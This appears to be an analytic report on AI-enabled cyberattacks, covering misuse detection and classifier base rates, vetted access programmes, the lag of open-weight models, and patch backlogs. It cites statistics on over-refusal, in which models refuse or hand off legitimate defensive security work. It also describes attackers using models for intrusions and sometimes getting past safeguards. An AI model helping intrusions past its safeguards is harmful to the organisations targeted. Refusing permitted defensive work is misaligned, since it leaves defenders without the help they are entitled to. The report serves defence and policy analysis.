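Heavy use can still help a provider indirectly, because a long attack gives it more requests to examine. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an innocent customer's, and each makes 200 requests. If the flags are independent, the attacker has a 98% chance of at least one flag, and the innocent customer has an 18% chance. If the provider waits for two flags before acting, it has a 91% chance of acting against the attacker and a less than 2% chance of acting against the innocent customer.

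This is a good reason to keep records for a while instead of judging each request separately. But the flags won't be independent for everyone. A professional who tests companies' defences with their permission makes many requests that look like an attacker's, so the classifier may flag that person repeatedly.

### A hundred attackers among a million accounts

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a million accounts do security-related work and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 attackers and 9,999 innocent customers.

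Let *b* be the share of accounts that are malicious, known as the base rate, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged account is malicious is:

s · b / (s · b + f · (1 − b))

With *b* at 0.0001, *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.01, about 0.9% of flagged accounts belong to attackers. A company that suspended every flagged account would cut off about 105 innocent customers for each attacker. Catching every attacker instead of 95% of them would barely change that ratio. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to attackers, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 innocent accounts.

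A second check by a person can help a lot. In the table, reviewers recognise 90% of the attackers that the detector flagged. The last two rows show the results if reviewers wrongly confirm 10% or only 1% of the innocent accounts.

| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
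| Confirmed by reviewers who are wrong about 10% of innocent accounts | about 86 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Confirmed by reviewers who are wrong about 1% of innocent accounts | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The more careful reviewers cut the number of wrongly suspended customers from about 10,000 to 100, but let about nine more attackers through. At 15 minutes per account, they would need about 2,500 hours, well over a year of work for one person. They would also have to be very skilled, because the innocent accounts they review are the ones that look most like attackers. A reviewer who doesn't know who a customer is, or whether a company has agreed to a test, may be unable to tell legitimate testing from an attack.

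An attack can finish while the account waits for review, so a provider that wants to stop attacks in progress has to act on some automatic alarms immediately. Mild measures make sense for this, because sending 1% of innocent users to a weaker model for one request is a nuisance, while closing their accounts could stop their work altogether.

Anthropic also uses a second automatic check. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that for Claude Opus 5, a simple detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious on to a more thorough check. This saves money because the thorough check runs on only a small share of requests.

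### What providers have caught, and how late

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity set off its detection systems. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

By then, the group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. It had copied data from at least one technology company and seems to have given other teams its access to some networks. Closing the Claude accounts would not have ended that access. Anthropic hasn't published the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

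A human operator still made the main decisions, such as approving each move from scouting to attack, but the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. An attacker working at this speed can do a lot of damage during a ten-day investigation, even though ten days is quick by police standards.

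Later cases followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they had already done |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | More than 20 | Took hundreds of gigabytes of data, and copied over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body |
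| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Broke into an education company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency |
| Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | No total given | Took more than a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 business customers of another |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Got inside at least 14 organisations and copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes |

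In each case, Anthropic intervened after the attacker had done serious damage. It may still have prevented more, since several of these attackers were working through long lists of targets. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, which are unlikely to include accounts it closed on their first day, so they probably make detection look slower than it usually is.

Some attackers paid nothing for computing power because they used stolen access keys. The activist's month-long campaign ran entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and a ShinyHunters member used one stolen key for about three weeks. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its rightful owner, so payment and identity records point to the wrong person. One ShinyHunters break-in went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

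Anthropic found no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period and credits the models' stronger safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it finds. If it caught 100 attackers in a year, that number wouldn't show whether it had missed 10 others or 10,000.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

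These cases have pushed providers to act sooner. Anthropic's most capable models now have classifiers that block prohibited requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware. OpenAI similarly monitors how its own staff and systems use the Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that read the model's reasoning and alert a security team, which can interrupt risky activity. Attackers sometimes get past such safeguards.

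### Different access for different customers

Checking customers in advance would make a larger share of the detector's alarms correct. Suppose, in the earlier example, 90% of the innocent users prove who they are and move to a separate programme, and no attacker gets in with them. Among the remaining accounts, the detector still flags 95 attackers but only about 1,000 innocent customers. Roughly 9% of its alarms are now correct, up from 0.9%. The verified users can also work with fewer interruptions.

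When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to only eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access by June. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a further expansion in August through security companies, and $35 million in credits to help open-source developers fix flaws.

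In June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with its hacking safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that cover hacking, biology and attempts to copy the model. In Anthropic's tests, these classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though the testers didn't try to get around them.

The classifiers achieve this partly by blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After the government restricted the model in June over a reported weakness, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged ordinary programming by mistake more often.

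OpenAI's programme for defenders is called Daybreak. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens the safeguards on some general models for work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Its upper tier, Daybreak Red, includes models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced one of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August.

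OpenAI tested how often each version would carry out advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one exploit. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, compared with 57.3% for the previous security model. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, so nearly all the refusals on this test must have come from Sol's own training. Blue may be much more useful for everyday defensive work, which the test didn't cover.

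Since October, Anthropic has had three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. The table compares them with Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as reviewing code and testing fixes |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised attack tests and research on new flaws |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defence, including checking whether a flaw is real |
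| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Authorised attack tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids |

These checks require much more than a credit card number. Anthropic asks individuals for a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph. For the middle tier, a testing firm must show evidence such as professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. Even in the top tier, it prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

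An approved account is also more valuable to a thief. Anthropic says one criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened their login rules, and since September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key. Neither lets members resell their access.

Access to the newest models remains limited. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI kept its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users and loosened them only for Red users. The newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, required separate approval. Independent researchers could not apply for Red, however skilled they were, and Anthropic's upper two tiers have the same restriction.

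### What refusals cost defenders

Many defenders say safeguards get in their way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that they have met high refusal rates across the leading models. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes what happened when its writer asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of the team's own open-source project. One stopped early, and the other tried to hand the job to a weaker model.

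The same newsletter gives the example of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform during a test in July 2026. The leading commercial models failed to help Hugging Face respond, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. A refusal during an attack is especially harmful because the defender may have only hours to find out what the intruder has done.

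*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real requests from a US college competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. The models refused even more often when users said they had permission.

The second result is easier to justify than it seems, because a model can't check whether such a statement is true, and an attacker can make it as easily as a defender. This is a strong reason to verify customers outside the conversation. The first result is harder to justify, because the wording of a request shouldn't matter if its meaning is the same. *Defensive Refusal Bias* adds that refusals affect automated defenders most, since they may be unable to rephrase a request or try again.

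Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic says it made Fable 5's classifiers overly broad so that it could release the model sooner. When the classifiers flag a request, Fable 5 switches to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says an answer from that model is much better than a refusal. In its early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all customers, most of whom probably never ask about security, so the share for security professionals could be far higher. Opus 5, which came out later, switches less often.

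Both companies direct security professionals to their vetted programmes. This helps those who qualify, though Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions. A company under attack can't wait two weeks, so companies have to apply before they need the help.

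Some defenders object to the provider having the final say. *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, argues that organisations should have a second model ready for when the first refuses, and should control the safeguards themselves. That would suit a large company with a good security team, but it would be a bad general rule because attackers could switch off any safeguards they controlled.

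Governments can make providers even more cautious. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Graham Helton compares vetted access to banks' "know your customer" checks and suggests that AI companies, like banks, could become liable for what their customers do. A provider that is liable for attackers it fails to catch, but not for defenders it turns away, has good reason to refuse too many requests.

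The June restriction on Fable 5 raised the same concern. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts feared companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on. One of the experts, Katie Moussouris, had seen the findings behind the restriction and said they involved requests meant to support defensive work.

Better refusal rules could reduce the conflict. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated purpose. A provider would consider how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how harmful that attack could be and how much skill it would take. It would weigh these against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing.

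Under such a rule, a model would readily help someone fix a known flaw, even if the request contained alarming words. Requests for a working exploit would still be hard to judge, because a professional tester and a criminal can need the same program, so the provider would still have to know who is asking.

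## How long do these controls hold once open-weight models catch up?

Going by the UK government's published measurements, AI companies' controls can keep a new level of hacking ability away from most attackers for about four to seven months. By then, another developer has usually released an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run unsupervised. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix their software, but so far they have found flaws much faster than they have fixed them.

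### After the download

A model's weights are the parameters that training produced, stored as files. Someone who runs a copy on their own machines sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has nothing to review and no account to close. If the developer learns that criminals are using the model, it can take the files off its website, but existing copies will keep working. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this loss of control permanent and adds that users can remove a model's safeguards.

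Those safeguards are often weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's security tasks, but the refusals barely affected the tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

Running a leading open model still takes expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Few people own eight, but the new US rule on remote access starts to apply only at about 570.

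Most attackers would find it easier to pay a company that hosts the model. A host can keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer who loses one account can take the same model to a less careful host or run it on rented chips.

### How far behind are open models?

AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their release dates.

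| Open model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, which slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. It had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two ranges overlap and the new one is based on only two models.

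Every model had the same token budget. On the short tasks, each got five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed model. On "The Last Ones", each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

At list prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore buy 71 times as many tokens from V4-Pro as from Opus. By the earlier rule of thumb, a model needs about three times the tokens to match one released two to three months later. Using 71 times as many tokens would therefore make up for a lag of 8 to 12 months, which might be enough to cancel V4-Pro's lag entirely.

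That calculation assumes V4-Pro would keep improving over a very long run, which is doubtful. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard or the model was bad at sustaining a long plan, and more tokens might not have solved either problem. V4-Pro's low price is more useful on easy targets. It cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, on tasks that both models solved every time.

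The lag is also shortest on the day an open model comes out, because closed models keep improving until the next open release. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2, but NIST reports that British and American testers found that it performed significantly below the most recent leading models.

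GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one will match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### What defenders have done with the time

Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, is the best test so far of how much a delay helps defenders. After one month, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

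The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check either number. They can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners often fix their own software without announcing it, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out.

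The open-source figures are much less encouraging. The table compares Anthropic's count for May 22, quoted on the security site Openwall (2026), with the count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
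| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that pace, the backlog would take almost four years to clear even if the reports stopped. The actual situation is somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and some reports don't need a fix. For example, the maintainers of curl decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

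The curl figures come from the security company VulnCheck, one of the project's strongest critics. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with the 217 marked as fixed and calls this "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because Anthropic (2026) counts every crash or suspected flaw as a "candidate" before anyone has checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates.

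The count of 217 fixes comes from Anthropic's public ledger, and it is unclear why it is so much lower than the other count of 629. VulnCheck's claim about the trend is better supported. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained 15 fixes while Anthropic's models produced almost 12,000 new candidates.

Maintainers are short of time, as are the people who check the reports. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Companies that own their code can patch faster. Customers using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

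A delay of a few months therefore helps a lot if a company can find and fix flaws in its own software and then update it, but it helps volunteer projects and everyone who relies on their code much less. The fixes will also help less if later open models find different flaws. A model trained differently may do so, just as a new fuzzer often finds bugs that earlier ones missed.

### From a fix to an exploit in hours

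A security patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn about the flaw it fixes. Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos Preview could build exploits from patches released in early 2026, after the model's training data ended.

| | Firefox | Core of Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to produce all of them | About 12 hours | Within 18 hours |

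The Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Each exploit gave full control of a machine to someone who already had limited access, so an attacker would still need to get that access another way.

SecurityWeek cites Anthropic's figure that Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of the devices in a managed fleet. An attacker with an exploit after 18 hours would have about six days before most of those devices were patched. Firefox users were exposed for longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits* reports that the first exploit was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla shipped the version containing the fix.

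Weaker models managed much less. On Firefox, Opus 4.8 produced two exploits and Opus 4.6 one. Since GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, open models could probably do a little of this work by June 2026. An open model as good as Mythos Preview would make such work far more common.

The same speed complicates decisions about when to publish a flaw's details. Researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix comes out. Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027. There is less reason to wait once a fix is public, because keeping the details secret then offers less protection than it used to. But a shorter deadline could give attackers the details of a flaw before maintainers can fix it.

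### Does more computing power favour attackers or defenders?

Software makers have an advantage in finding flaws because they hold the source code, can search before release, and can often use better models through the vetted programmes. An attacker who comes later with a similar model has to find something they missed, which may take a much bigger budget than theirs, as in the earlier fuzzing example. More computing power increases the software makers' advantage if they search first and fix everything they find.

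But defenders must also install every fix on every system, because an attacker may need only one that is unpatched. Suppose a company has 100 systems connected to the internet, and each has a 99% chance of being fully patched. If these chances are independent, all 100 are patched only 37% of the time. Extra computing power makes it easier to look for an unpatched system, but does less to speed up the testing, approval and restarts that delay patches.

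For now, more computing power probably favours attackers wherever organisations are slow to patch. It could favour defenders later, if software makers find most flaws before release and updates install quickly and automatically. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more eventually, but describes the present as a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and fix them slowly.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, is also pessimistic about the near future. According to Martin, Chismon argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little when an automated attack fails, while a faulty automated repair can shut down the defender's own business.

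In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes, each between two teams of AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. The two teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team used one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's.

| What counted as success | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
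| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defence: also kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers by the loosest standard, but that advantage disappeared once they also had to keep their services running. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 lost some service. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw.

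The result doesn't prove that attack and defence are equally hard. With 46 teams, the true difference under the second defensive standard could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 points in the attackers'. The comparison also depends heavily on how success is defined. Attackers failed to get in 72% of the time, often against teams that had patched nothing, and those teams get no credit under the strictest standard. The defenders started with full control of their machines, human operators sometimes helped the agents, and the 15-minute limit left little time for a long attack. Current models could easily give a different result.

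There is little sign so far that attackers are using the flaws found through Glasswing. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly listed vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. This is reassuring about those flaws, but provides little evidence about flaws that attackers find themselves and keep secret.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sees a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Those patches protect Linux users who install them, but until users do, attackers may be able to use each patch as a starting point for an exploit.

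### Should governments restrict open weights?

The argument for restrictions is that a dangerous model can't be recalled once released. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that open models let more people automate attacks, and that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for developers leave significant gaps in addressing this risk.

Openness also has substantial benefits, several of which matter to security teams. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to a specific task and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work. During the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 after leading commercial models had failed to help, which shows why a defender might want a model that no provider can switch off.

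Restricting access to one company's model can't be a lasting solution, as Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. But Uren's claim in June that open models had already made access controls pointless was premature. AISI's own tests put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading models, and Kimi K3 still trailed them in July.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They consider AI-driven attacks inevitable and want defenders to build strong offensive agents first, so that defenders can predict what attackers will do. The paper proposes confining these agents to audited test networks to prevent misuse, and using the findings to train defensive agents. But it also argues that even closely held models can leak. A leaked agent trained specifically for hacking could be more dangerous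 than the general models attackers already have.

A ban on releasing dangerous weights would do little to stop attackers unless China took part, since GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are all Chinese. A waiting period between a model's launch and the release of its weights might be easier to agree on. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release its weights by July 27, and British and American testers examined the model during that time. Eleven days is long enough for some tests but far too short for most organisations to prepare. Several months would be more useful, but would also delay the benefits to defenders who can't get into the vetted programmes.

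### Preparing for the end of the delay

The NCSC assumes in its advice that attackers will get these abilities. Its December 1 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), responds to AISI's Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies reports that the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The agency also warns that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

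The NCSC's first priority is systems connected to the internet. It advises organisations to disconnect any that don't need to be online, patch the rest within hours and monitor them continuously for signs of a break-in. It says they should replace or disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside. For the rest of the network, it recommends stronger logins, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

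Many organisations will struggle to patch within hours. Axios notes that security teams often have to test a patch first to avoid crashes, and that many patches require downtime. A small company without security staff may never manage to patch that quickly, so it has more to gain from taking systems offline, which protects them from both known and undiscovered flaws.
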